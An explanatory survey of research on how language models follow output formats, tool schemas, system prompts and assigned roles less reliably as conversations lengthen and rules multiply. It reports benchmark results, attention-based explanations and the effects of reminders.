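# How language models become less reliable at output formats, tool schemas and assigned roles as their context grows

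## How instructions, tools and roles reach a model

A large language model continues a sequence of text, one small piece at a time. Developers now build these models into other software, which often needs more than a good answer in plain prose. A billing program may need a record with fixed fields. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by using tools such as a search engine or a file editor, has to request each tool in a form that the tool's software accepts. A model that negotiates for a buyer has to stay in the buyer's role. Models can become less reliable at all of this as a conversation or task grows longer, often without any error message. The causes are hard to identify because almost everything in a long session grows at once.

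### Tokens and the context window

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model processes to produce the next one, and the context length is the current number of tokens in that sequence. The context window is the maximum context length, counting input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows*, in its developer documentation, lists a window of one million tokens for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool definitions, messages, tool results and attached documents all take up room in the window, as do the answer in progress and any reasoning that the model writes first.

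Each turn's input contains the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and the model's reply becomes part of the next turn's input. The context therefore grows even when the user types a single word. Anthropic's API rejects a request whose input alone exceeds the context window. If one of its newer models reaches the limit while writing a reply, it stops there and the API returns a code giving the reason.

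Long before that point, the software around the model (the harness) may start to edit the history by deleting old tool results or replacing older messages with a summary (compaction). By default, the interface drops the reasoning from earlier turns for some Claude models and keeps it for others. The transcript on a user's screen may therefore differ from what the model processed.

### A short agent context, in order

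OpenAI's guide to harmony, the text format the company trained its gpt-oss models on, contains a worked example where a user asks about the weather and the model has a weather tool. The table lists the parts of the sequence in order, and its last row adds the reply that would follow. JSON is a plain-text notation for records with named fields.

| Part | Message role | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
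| Settings | system | The model's name, two dates, the level of reasoning, the permitted kinds of output |
| System prompt | developer | An instruction to use a friendly tone |
| Tool schemas | developer (same message) | Three tools; the weather tool has a required location and an optional unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| User message | user | A question about the weather in San Francisco |
| Reasoning | assistant | A note about the need for the weather tool |
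| Tool call | assistant | The tool's name and a JSON record with the location |
| Tool result | tool | A JSON record: sunny, temperature 20 |
| Reply | assistant | A friendly sentence about the weather |

To use a tool, the model writes a request and stops. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and starts the model again. The tool schema, the machine-readable definition of the tool's name and parameters, is also text in the sequence. A developer's rule and a line of weather data returned by a tool reach the model in the same form, and the model can distinguish them only by their wording and the markers around them.

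### Message roles and assigned roles

Software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. A template then turns the list into tokens. The chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a library for running language models. Special tokens mark the boundaries. In OpenAI's format, token 200006 opens a message, the name of the role follows, token 200008 separates this header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. In a tool result, the tool's name replaces the role.

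Models learn these marks in training, and even models fine-tuned from the same base can use different ones, as Hugging Face shows with two examples. It warns that the wrong marks make performance drastically worse. If the template leaves out the mark that opens the assistant's message, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Keeping track of who said what therefore depends on a few tokens per message, which the harness must write correctly and the model must have learned to respond to. When a model attributes words to the wrong speaker, the harness may have written the wrong tokens or the model may have responded incorrectly to the right ones.

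Message roles also carry rank. If instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models should put system before developer, then user, assistant and tool.

An assigned role, unlike a message role, is the job or identity that the text gives a model. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. "Pirate" is the assigned role, while "system" is the message role of the instruction and "assistant" is the message role of the chatbot's answer. Every message has a role label, but the pirate role is stated only in a sentence near the beginning and reinforced by any pirate talk that follows.

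A model can lose its assigned role without confusing the message roles, and vice versa. For example, a model told to talk like a pirate may slip back into ordinary English even though every message is still labeled correctly. It may also keep talking like a pirate but attribute its own earlier suggestion to the user.

### Checking a format, a tool call and a role

A valid format is the easiest outcome to check because a parser, a program that reads text according to a fixed grammar, either accepts the output or rejects it. A second program can compare the fields with the declared schema. OpenAI warns that including a schema in the prompt influences the output but does not guarantee that it will match the schema. To guarantee a match, a developer has to block non-conforming tokens during generation, which is called constrained decoding.

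The program can only roughly check looser rules, such as "mention this phrase". *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study of how many rules a model can follow at once, cites a well-known benchmark whose checker marked correct answers as wrong because it did not recognise a required phrase inside formatting marks.

A tool call needs two checks. First, a program checks that the tool exists, that the required parameters are present and that their values are of the permitted kind. In the weather example, a call that omits the location or asks for kelvin fails this check. A call for Oakland passes even though the user asked about San Francisco, so the tester also compares the call with a reference call from a correct solution. This second check can be too strict. The schema in OpenAI's example describes the location as city and state, but the sample call gives only "San Francisco", which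 would fail an exact match with "San Francisco, CA".

Whether a model has kept to its assigned role is usually a matter of judgement, so testers ask a human or a second model, called the judge. Judge models make large errors even on easier questions. Kutomanov reports an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten simultaneous formatting instructions, in which the judge passed 65.7% of responses as fully compliant and a program passed 21.3%. In another benchmark, the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, which is about as large as the decline the benchmark measured over 50 turns. These tests covered rules about style, language and format. For roles, there is often no program to compare the judge with, so the judge's error is unknown unless people label a sample by hand.

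### Five loads that rise together

Suppose an agent has spent an hour repairing a program. Its input has grown because it has read many files, and its own output has grown too. There have been more turns, the user has added rules, and the context limit is closer. If the agent now breaks its JSON format, any of these five changes could be responsible, and the remedies differ. For example, shortening the documents will not help if the problem is too many rules.

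Input length is different from nearness to the context window's limit, though the two are easy to confuse. A context of 190,000 tokens fills 95% of a 200,000-token window but only 19% of a million-token one. Anthropic's interface writes a running count of the remaining tokens into the context of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the distance to the limit becomes part of their input.

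To find a cause, an experimenter has to vary one load and hold the others constant. Kutomanov describes a test with dialogues of up to 20 turns in which the share of requirements that models fulfilled fell from 0.81 to 0.64. The number of requirements in force also rose over those turns, to as many as six, so the decline alone doesn't show whether the longer dialogue or the longer list of requirements was responsible. When the experimenters repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, the share rose by 22.3 points on average, so a good part of the difficulty was in finding requirements scattered over the dialogue.

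Rules that apply to the same text also constrain each other, as a word limit constrains the number of paragraphs, and each added rule makes the task itself harder. Kutomanov considers this the main defect of existing tests.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, comes closer to a clean design. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of project rules when a session starts. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, varying the features of that file under controlled conditions. One rule told the agent to begin every function with a fixed comment, and a parser checked whether it did. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance, though 500 lines take up little of the context window. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function in a session, with much of the drop in the first three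 or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It also doesn't isolate the effect of output, because each function the agent writes lengthens the context and adds a step.

The effect of a chain of dependent steps needs to be considered separately because it can be mistaken for the effect of any of the five loads. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents on tasks of growing length with their natural history, a compressed history and a heavily padded history. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the natural history and 33% with the padded one, a difference well within chance. Padding lowered the level of success but did not speed up the decline. With the compressed history, the odds fell faster, by about 50% per doubling, but compression presumably removes useful information as well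 as tokens, so this figure does not isolate the effect of length. Putting all the operations into a single prompt left the rate of decline about the same, which is evidence against the number of turns being the cause.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a similar result on coding tasks, without an intervention. Deeper tasks, meaning those with more repairs that depend on each other, generally had longer contexts. Most of that growth occurred by a depth of four repairs, but scores kept falling at greater depths. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths.

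### What length does by itself

One of two older findings that still shape most discussion of long contexts comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Liu and colleagues. In Kutomanov's account, they gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document with the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was at the very beginning or end, and dropped noticeably when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 did worse with the right document in the middle than with no documents at all. If the pattern carried over to agents, they would be more likely to miss a rule that the user gave halfway through than the system prompt at the start or the latest message at the end.

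The second is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation. In its main test, models answered a question using one relevant sentence hidden in other text, and only the amount of that text changed. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the question and sentence were less similar in meaning. The models handled the same question-sentence pairs well in short inputs, so the difficulty of the pairs cannot explain the fall. Adding one misleading sentence on the same topic lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

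Chroma tried the sentence in eleven positions and found no notable difference, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. The effect of position probably depends on the task. When models had to copy a long row of identical words with one odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came early. In that test, however, the output grows with the input.

In its most practical comparison, Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. Every model did better with the short version. With the long version, models also had to find the relevant text, so the gap may not be due to length alone. Chroma works on retrieval, so evidence for short, well-chosen contexts suits its business, but it published the code so others can repeat the tests.

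The particular models behind both findings are now dated. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 26 newer models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. When the range was extended from 128,000 tokens to the full million, overall scores fell by 24.3% on average. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. It also varied by task within models. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the input stayed near 98. For models with smaller context windows, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of the input, so part of the average loss reflects missing text.

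Retrieval has since improved a great deal, and the strongest models can now find things in a long input. The software developer Simon Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test with eight hidden items at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. OpenAI released that model in September 2026 and has already released a newer version.

An agent needs to do more than find facts. *LEAPS* (2026) tested a group of mostly smaller models on contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. As length grew, recall stayed fairly steady, but state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a long chain of changes, declined smoothly. Keeping track of a formatting rule that the user has amended twice, or a job that has passed from one agent to another, seems more like state tracking than recall. High retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will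 keep using its format, tools and role correctly.

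## System prompts that lose force in long conversations

A developer normally writes the system prompt once, and it stays at the start of the context as the conversation grows. Users had long complained that chatbots stray from these instructions in long chats when Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of the problem in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. The models they tested are several generations old, so their numbers are outdated, but later studies still cite their explanation.

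### Two chatbots in conversation

In the experiment, two copies of one model talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. The first copy played the user and opened with a random question, such as one about celebrity culture. The experiment tested the second copy, whose prompt might tell it to always reply in French. The conversation lasted eight rounds, and each copy sent one message per round.

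To measure drift, Li and colleagues went back to each round and replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what a tourist does in London. The model answered the probe, and a short program, rather than a judge model, scored its answer between 0 and 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. Because the probe stayed the same, a lower score late in the conversation cannot be due to harder questions. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

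Across 200 conversations between two copies of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with random pairs of system prompts, the model followed its own prompt less and less. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, an effect that later studies found in negotiating agents. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%. Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt and concluded that the partner's prompt did not cause the drift.

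These conversations were short, since Llama 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens, about 2% of a 200,000-token window. But eight rounds may have filled much of that smaller window, so the test can't separate the effects of context length, nearness to the limit and number of turns.

### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, each of the model's many attention heads scores every token in the context so far. The head converts each score into a weight by dividing e^score by the sum of e^score over all those tokens. The weights add up to one, so every token added to the context takes some of the weight that could otherwise go to the system prompt.

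Take one head and a system prompt of 200 tokens. If all tokens have equal scores, the prompt gets 200/2,000, or 10%, of the attention in a 2,000-token context. In a 200,000-token context it gets 0.1%. To keep its 10% there, the prompt's tokens need higher scores than the rest. If their advantage is *a*, the prompt's share is

200e^*a* / (200e^*a* + 199,800).

Setting this to 0.1 gives e^*a* = 111, so *a* is about 4.7. Each prompt token then weighs as much as 111 other tokens. The advantage needed grows by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, and a trained attention head may well provide it.

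This shows how dilution could work, but it doesn't prove that dilution causes drift. Scores in a real head are far from equal, and Li and colleagues' measurements don't fit the equal-score picture. They followed one head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. With equal scores, it would have shrunk with every token, whoever wrote it. Based on a derivation for a simplified model, they tentatively suggest that generated tokens stay in roughly the same region of the model's internal space as the system prompt, while the user's text brings in tokens from outside that region.

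The evidence linking attention to drift is also weak. The attention measurements come from the 7-billion-parameter model and the main drift measurements from the 70-billion-parameter one, and Li and colleagues say they observed only that the two occur together. Low attention weight on the prompt also doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt has little influence, because later tokens can carry information that earlier layers took from it.

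The proposed fix, split-softmax, directly raises the prompt's share of attention. It replaces the share, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights of all other tokens to compensate. With k = 1/3, a share of 0.1% becomes 10% and a share of 10% becomes about 46%, so the increase is proportionally largest where the share has fallen furthest. The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial API don't have.

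Forcing attention onto the prompt can damage other abilities, so Li and colleagues compared methods at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by the same amount. Split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better in the later rounds but used up much of the context window. Increasing attention to the prompt reduced drift, which is some evidence that attention matters for compliance, but it doesn't show that a fall in attention caused the drift in the first place.

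### Rules that have to last fifty turns

In two other tests from 2024, the user adds rules during the conversation. MMMT-IF, the 20-turn test described earlier in which repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points, uses conversations about images and rules such as a limit on sentence length or a required first letter. According to Kutomanov, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every rule when one was in force but 74% of them when there were six, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance fell from 68% to 40%. In Multi-IF, which has only three turns, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707, and models increasingly broke rules that they had followed a turn or two before. Because both tests add rules as the conversation goes on, neither isolates the effect of age on a single rule.

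In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) kept the number of rules constant in some conditions. They took rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and kept 1,446 after removing unsuitable ones, including those that models follow without being told. Simulated users asked 50 everyday questions per conversation, none of which depended on an earlier answer. The rules came in the user's messages, not in a system prompt. A response counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct responses fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

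| How the rules arrive | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 | 10.5 |
| Three rules at the start | 38 | 24 |
| One rule, replaced every ten turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| One rule, then two more, ten turns apart | 65 | 40 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

Going from one rule to three added about 12 points to the average loss. The paper's introduction exaggerates the effect of extra rules by reporting a loss of more than 11% for one rule and more than 38% for several at once. The second figure is an average over all the models, whereas the first is close to the loss of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best-ranked model. The models also differed widely. With one rule, GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points and the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 54.5.

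As mentioned earlier, this benchmark's judge rejected 11.5% of correct answers. Those errors lower the scores but probably did not cause the decline. The judge read one answer and one rule at a time, so its input did not grow with the conversation, and its mistakes should affect the first and last turns about equally.

Nearness to the context limit can't be the whole explanation either. Gemini's conversations with one rule averaged about 34,000 tokens, in a window of more than a million. Some of the other models did reach their limit, and the harness then dropped the oldest messages, which in the one-rule condition included the rule. This may explain part of the 35.5-point loss for GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. In the condition with random changes, however, the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns, and the average loss was still 27 points.

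In the replacement condition, the user cancelled the old rule and gave a new one, and average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The context was far longer by then, so length alone had not made the models unable to follow a rule. The number of tokens or replies since the user stated the rule seems to matter more. Context length or conversation history may still matter, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn.

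### The timing and content of reminders

If models follow a recent rule better than an old one, the obvious remedy is to repeat the old one. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to repeat a rule and what the reminder should contain. They ran 1,200 conversations with four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Researchers use such simulated students to test teaching software.

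Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models read the latest four messages and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54. The judges did not see the student's instructions. On the fixed schedule, the student received a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it received one whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

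All groups started with an average score of 26 to 28. The table's last column shows how much more slowly the score fell than without reminders, counting from when reminders could first take effect.

| Content of the reminder | Schedule | Reminders per conversation | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
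| Two general sentences | Adaptive | 5 (median) | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full role description | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full role description | Adaptive | 4 (median) | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions on specific behaviours | Adaptive | 3 (median) | 18.9 | 87% |

Role drift is therefore not confined to the models of 2023. It also appeared within 28 turns of ordinary chat, which fill only a small part of a current context window, so it doesn't require a very long conversation.

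Adaptive timing had no overall advantage, even though it led to more reminders. Leins and colleagues suggest that these reminders come too late, since the system reacts only after the student has drifted. Repeating the full role description worked better than the two general sentences, but the difference was modest and no longer significant when the researchers analysed the strong and moderate versions of the role separately.

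The benefit also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points on average from one rating to the next when no reminder came between them, and hardly changed when one did. These averages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the intervals without a reminder include the early decline before the first one. Still, a developer who relies on reminders will probably have to keep sending them. Using five reminders instead of three slightly reduced the decline but did not stop it.

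The 87% result needs more caution because the same ratings were used to write the reminders and to measure success. Before each of these reminders, another model compared the student's ratings for all 18 symptoms with those at the start and wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to express more or less. The student may have become better at producing what the questionnaire measures without staying closer to the role in general. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tried such instructions only with adaptive timing, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

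A more basic problem is that the score could fall even if the model kept to its role. It counts the symptoms visible in four messages, and a student who has already told the friend about the lost homework may move on to something else. A real student's score might fall too, so without human conversations for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the drop from 27.5 to 7.6 is a loss of the role. The study also left out students with few or no symptoms because earlier work had found hardly any drift in them. That would make sense if models drift back toward their ordinary behaviour, since those roles are already close to it.

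### The model's own earlier replies

The explanations so far assume that the old instruction gets weaker. A rival explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier mistakes. If a model that should write French slips into English once, that reply stays in the context as an example that the next reply may copy.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how earlier replies affect later ones. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' later messages from real chatbot conversations with different versions of the history. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, and sometimes better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly but kept the answers about equally on topic. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made the answers substantially worse.

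They then looked for errors that had spread from one reply to the next. A judge model found them in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. In one case, the user asked for data analysis code and later for a version that used a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first version, which introduced a bug. In the most common type of error, with 39 cases, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user's latest message asked for something else. This type is the closest to instruction drift.

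To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues took 96 of the faulty replies and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or other people's code. GPT-5.2 answered again, and the judge found no carried-over error in any of the 96, so extra text alone had not caused these errors. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history.

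Their mathematics test avoids the first problem because a wrong answer counts as wrong wherever it came from. The user revealed the details of a word problem over several turns, and models often committed to a solution too early. Removing the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the cases this fixed, the wrong answer had come from a detail the model invented many messages earlier. But removing replies also shortens the context, so this test does not rule out length as a cause.

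None of these experiments measured obedience to a system prompt, but the replacement condition in Canaverde and colleagues' benchmark offers some indirect evidence. By turn 41, the context held 40 replies written under other rules, yet the models followed a new rule about as well as they had followed the first one at turn 1. Old replies evidently do not prevent models from following a new instruction. They could still explain the faster decline that often came next, if their influence grows as the instruction gets older. A direct test would keep the rule's position and the context length constant and compare a history of replies that all obey the rule with one in which some break it.

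### Long conversations without loss

Some long conversations show no decline. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Each of the user's later messages contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. Each model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items.

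GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when Ma and Liu ran out of time, and the DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200. The users' messages alone totaled at least 56,000 words for GPT-4o and 80,000 for the DeepSeek model. When the user claimed that the project had a new code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu had expected both models to start forgetting, but they conclude that long conversations don't inevitably make a model worse at remembering its instructions.

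The result is a fair warning against assuming that drift always occurs, but the task was mostly recall, which the strongest models do well even in very long inputs. Ma and Liu say that tasks requiring more reasoning might turn out differently. The same paper shows that a model can recall an instruction without following it, even in a short conversation. Asked in a single message for an analysis of 1,000 words, GPT-4o wrote 326. A study that looked only at late turns might mistake this kind of failure for drift, so it also needs a score from the first turn.

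The models' own replies also worked as reminders, which a system prompt does not usually get. GPT-4o often restated the important facts word for word in its summaries, so a recent copy was nearly always in the context. A chatbot told to avoid pronouns has no reason to repeat that rule in its answers, so unless the harness repeats it, the only copy stays at the start of the conversation.

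## Formatting rules under a growing load

In a long conversation, new rules can accumulate while earlier ones get further back in the context. A system prompt can also overload a model with dozens of rules before the user has written anything. The average instruction in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real agents, has 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

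### Up to 160 rules in one prompt

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) increased the number of rules from 10 to 160 and kept the conversation to a single exchange. Five models wrote short essays on harmless topics. Five rules always applied: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words.

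Eliav wrote each list of rules in four layouts (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model answered 20 times for every combination, for a total of 160 responses per model at each number of rules. A program checked each response against every rule. The table gives the perfect-response rate, the percentage of responses that followed all the rules.

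| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Eliav describes the rate of perfect responses as zero by 80 rules for every model, but four of the 800 responses at that point were still perfect. None were perfect at 120 rules. A list of 160 short rules takes up perhaps a few thousand tokens, and every model had room for at least 180,000, so nearness to the context limit can't explain the decline.

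### What a rate of zero means

The perfect-response rate falls much faster than the compliance rate, which is the share of individual rules followed. If a model follows each of *N* rules with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect response is *p*^*N*. When *p* is 99%, that chance is 90% for 10 rules, 45% for 80 and 20% for 160.

This formula can come close to real results. In *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025), GPT-4o followed 85% of its rules when given ten at once. From that rate, the formula predicts that 20% of responses will follow all ten rules, and 21% did.

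Eliav's table shows a larger drop than multiplying a fixed per-rule rate would produce. Sonnet 5 followed all 10 rules in 93.8% of responses, which corresponds to 99.4% compliance per rule. At that level, about 60% of its responses to 80 rules should have been perfect, but none of the 160 were. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so if the errors were independent, compliance per rule had fallen from 99.4% to roughly 95% or lower. Sonnet 5 may still have been following 76 of the 80 rules in a typical response.

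A model given 160 rules could follow 97.5% of them and still produce no perfect response in 160 attempts. From that point, the perfect-response rate can't distinguish a model that breaks four rules from one that breaks a hundred.

The assumption of independent, equally difficult rules is also wrong here. Eliav looked at the five fixed rules separately and found the same floor at 80 rules. If errors were independent, each of the five would have to fail more than half the time to produce that floor. It seems more likely that one or two of them failed almost always. The word-count range is an obvious candidate, because a short essay had to include so many required words. One rule that always fails brings the perfect-response rate to zero, even if the model follows the other 79 every time.

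For software that rejects any response with a violation, the zero is the figure that matters, but it doesn't show that the models had lost track of most of their rules. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by spreading the rules over several turns, but has not yet tested whether that helps.

### Rules that compete for the same text

Rules that apply to the same text constrain each other, and the effect can be large. One of Kutomanov's examples is a limit of 79 characters per line of code. When this was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other style rules added, they followed it 2% and 20% of the time. Six rules are not many to keep track of, so the drop probably came more from how the rules constrained each other than from how many there were.

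Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion with up to ten instructions. They scored how much the instructions conflicted and found that growing conflict was an important factor in the decline. Some rules are also harder than others even when given alone, so the result for ten rules depends on which ten are used. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o with only one rule to follow always obeyed a ban on commas but wrote a specified number of characters only 62% of the time.

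Kutomanov's own test removes this interference. The text is a meaningless series of words, and each rule requires the model to replace one word with another wherever it occurs. Every word is a single token. No replacement restricts any other, and a program can compute the correct output in advance, so no judge is needed. Each occurrence of a word to be replaced is one trial, with a known place in the output and in the list of rules.

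A statistical model uses these trials to estimate how the chance of a correct replacement depends on text length, the word's position, the density of replacements, the number of rules and the rule's place in the list. Instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level.

Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, the only model measured so far, with 2,958 requests containing 642,430 trials. Its capacity was about 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, and about 18 to 19 at the highest density of replacements. The number of rules the model can follow is therefore limited even when the rules don't interfere with each other, and the limit depends on how often the model has to apply them. The 95% standard is lenient, since fewer than 1% of outputs with 100 replacements would be perfect if errors were independent. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so these results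 are weak evidence about current models, but others can repeat the method on newer ones.

The same model was tested on IFScale, a benchmark where the rules do compete for space. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a coherent business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. When given 50 words, GPT-4o mini included only 66% of them. Its much better result in the replacement test suggests that a large part of the difficulty came from fitting the words into a sensible report.

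Jaroslawicz and colleagues found three patterns of decline. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included nearly every required word when given up to about 150, then got worse as the number grew. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply at first and then levelled off at 7% to 15% accuracy, a pattern the researchers call exponential decay. These weaker models' errors were nearly all omissions, with few wrong forms of a word, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

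A model would produce the exponential curve simply by writing a report of its usual length and fitting in about 40 required words, however many it was given. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 of 50 words, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. It also took about the same time to write each report, so its reports were probably of similar length. Its problem may have been writing too little as much as losing track of the list. Even o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens when given 500 words, so including them all meant taking about every third word from the list.

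These scores are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first obtained curves similar to the original ones for three of the old models. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750. GPT-5.5 dipped at 4,000 words but still included 99% at 5,000. Arize has not published a formal paper, and its GPT-5.5 results come from only 92 calls.

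Current models can include 500 required words in a business report without missing one, while Sonnet 5 never wrote a perfect essay with 80 rules. Arize tested mostly stronger models, which may explain some of the difference. The tasks also differ, because the business report can be any length, while Eliav's essay had to stay within a word count and have a fixed number of paragraphs. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt is overloaded will probably learn more from looking for rules that compete than from counting them.

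### Layout, position and file size

Eliav found that no layout for the rules was best for every model. The clearest advantage for one layout was with Qwen 35B, whose compliance rate at 160 rules was 4.8 points higher with plain text than with Markdown bullets. Prose and tables caused a more serious problem for Gemini Flash, whose compliance rate at 80 rules was 10.7 points lower with prose and 15 points lower with a table than with plain text. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's hidden reasoning about the rules.

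With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the compliance rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. It made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5.

Eliav treats all four differences as statistically significant, but this is doubtful for the smallest, a gap of 1.8 points. With only 80 responses per placement, that gap could be significant only if every rule check counted as a separate observation, and checks on the same essay are not independent. The results are good evidence against a general rule such as "always use the system prompt", but they don't show which placement to choose for another model.

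Position within a list can matter too. In IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models missed words from the last third of the list more often than from the first third. The difference was largest when the list had about 150 to 200 words, and it shrank when the models were missing words throughout the list.

McMillan's experiment with Claude Code tested how position and file size affected compliance with a single rule, which told the agent to begin every function with a fixed comment. The table shows the main results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the position test, the file always had 250 lines.

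| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Line with the rule | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Files with instructions | one file, a second file, further files in subfolders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

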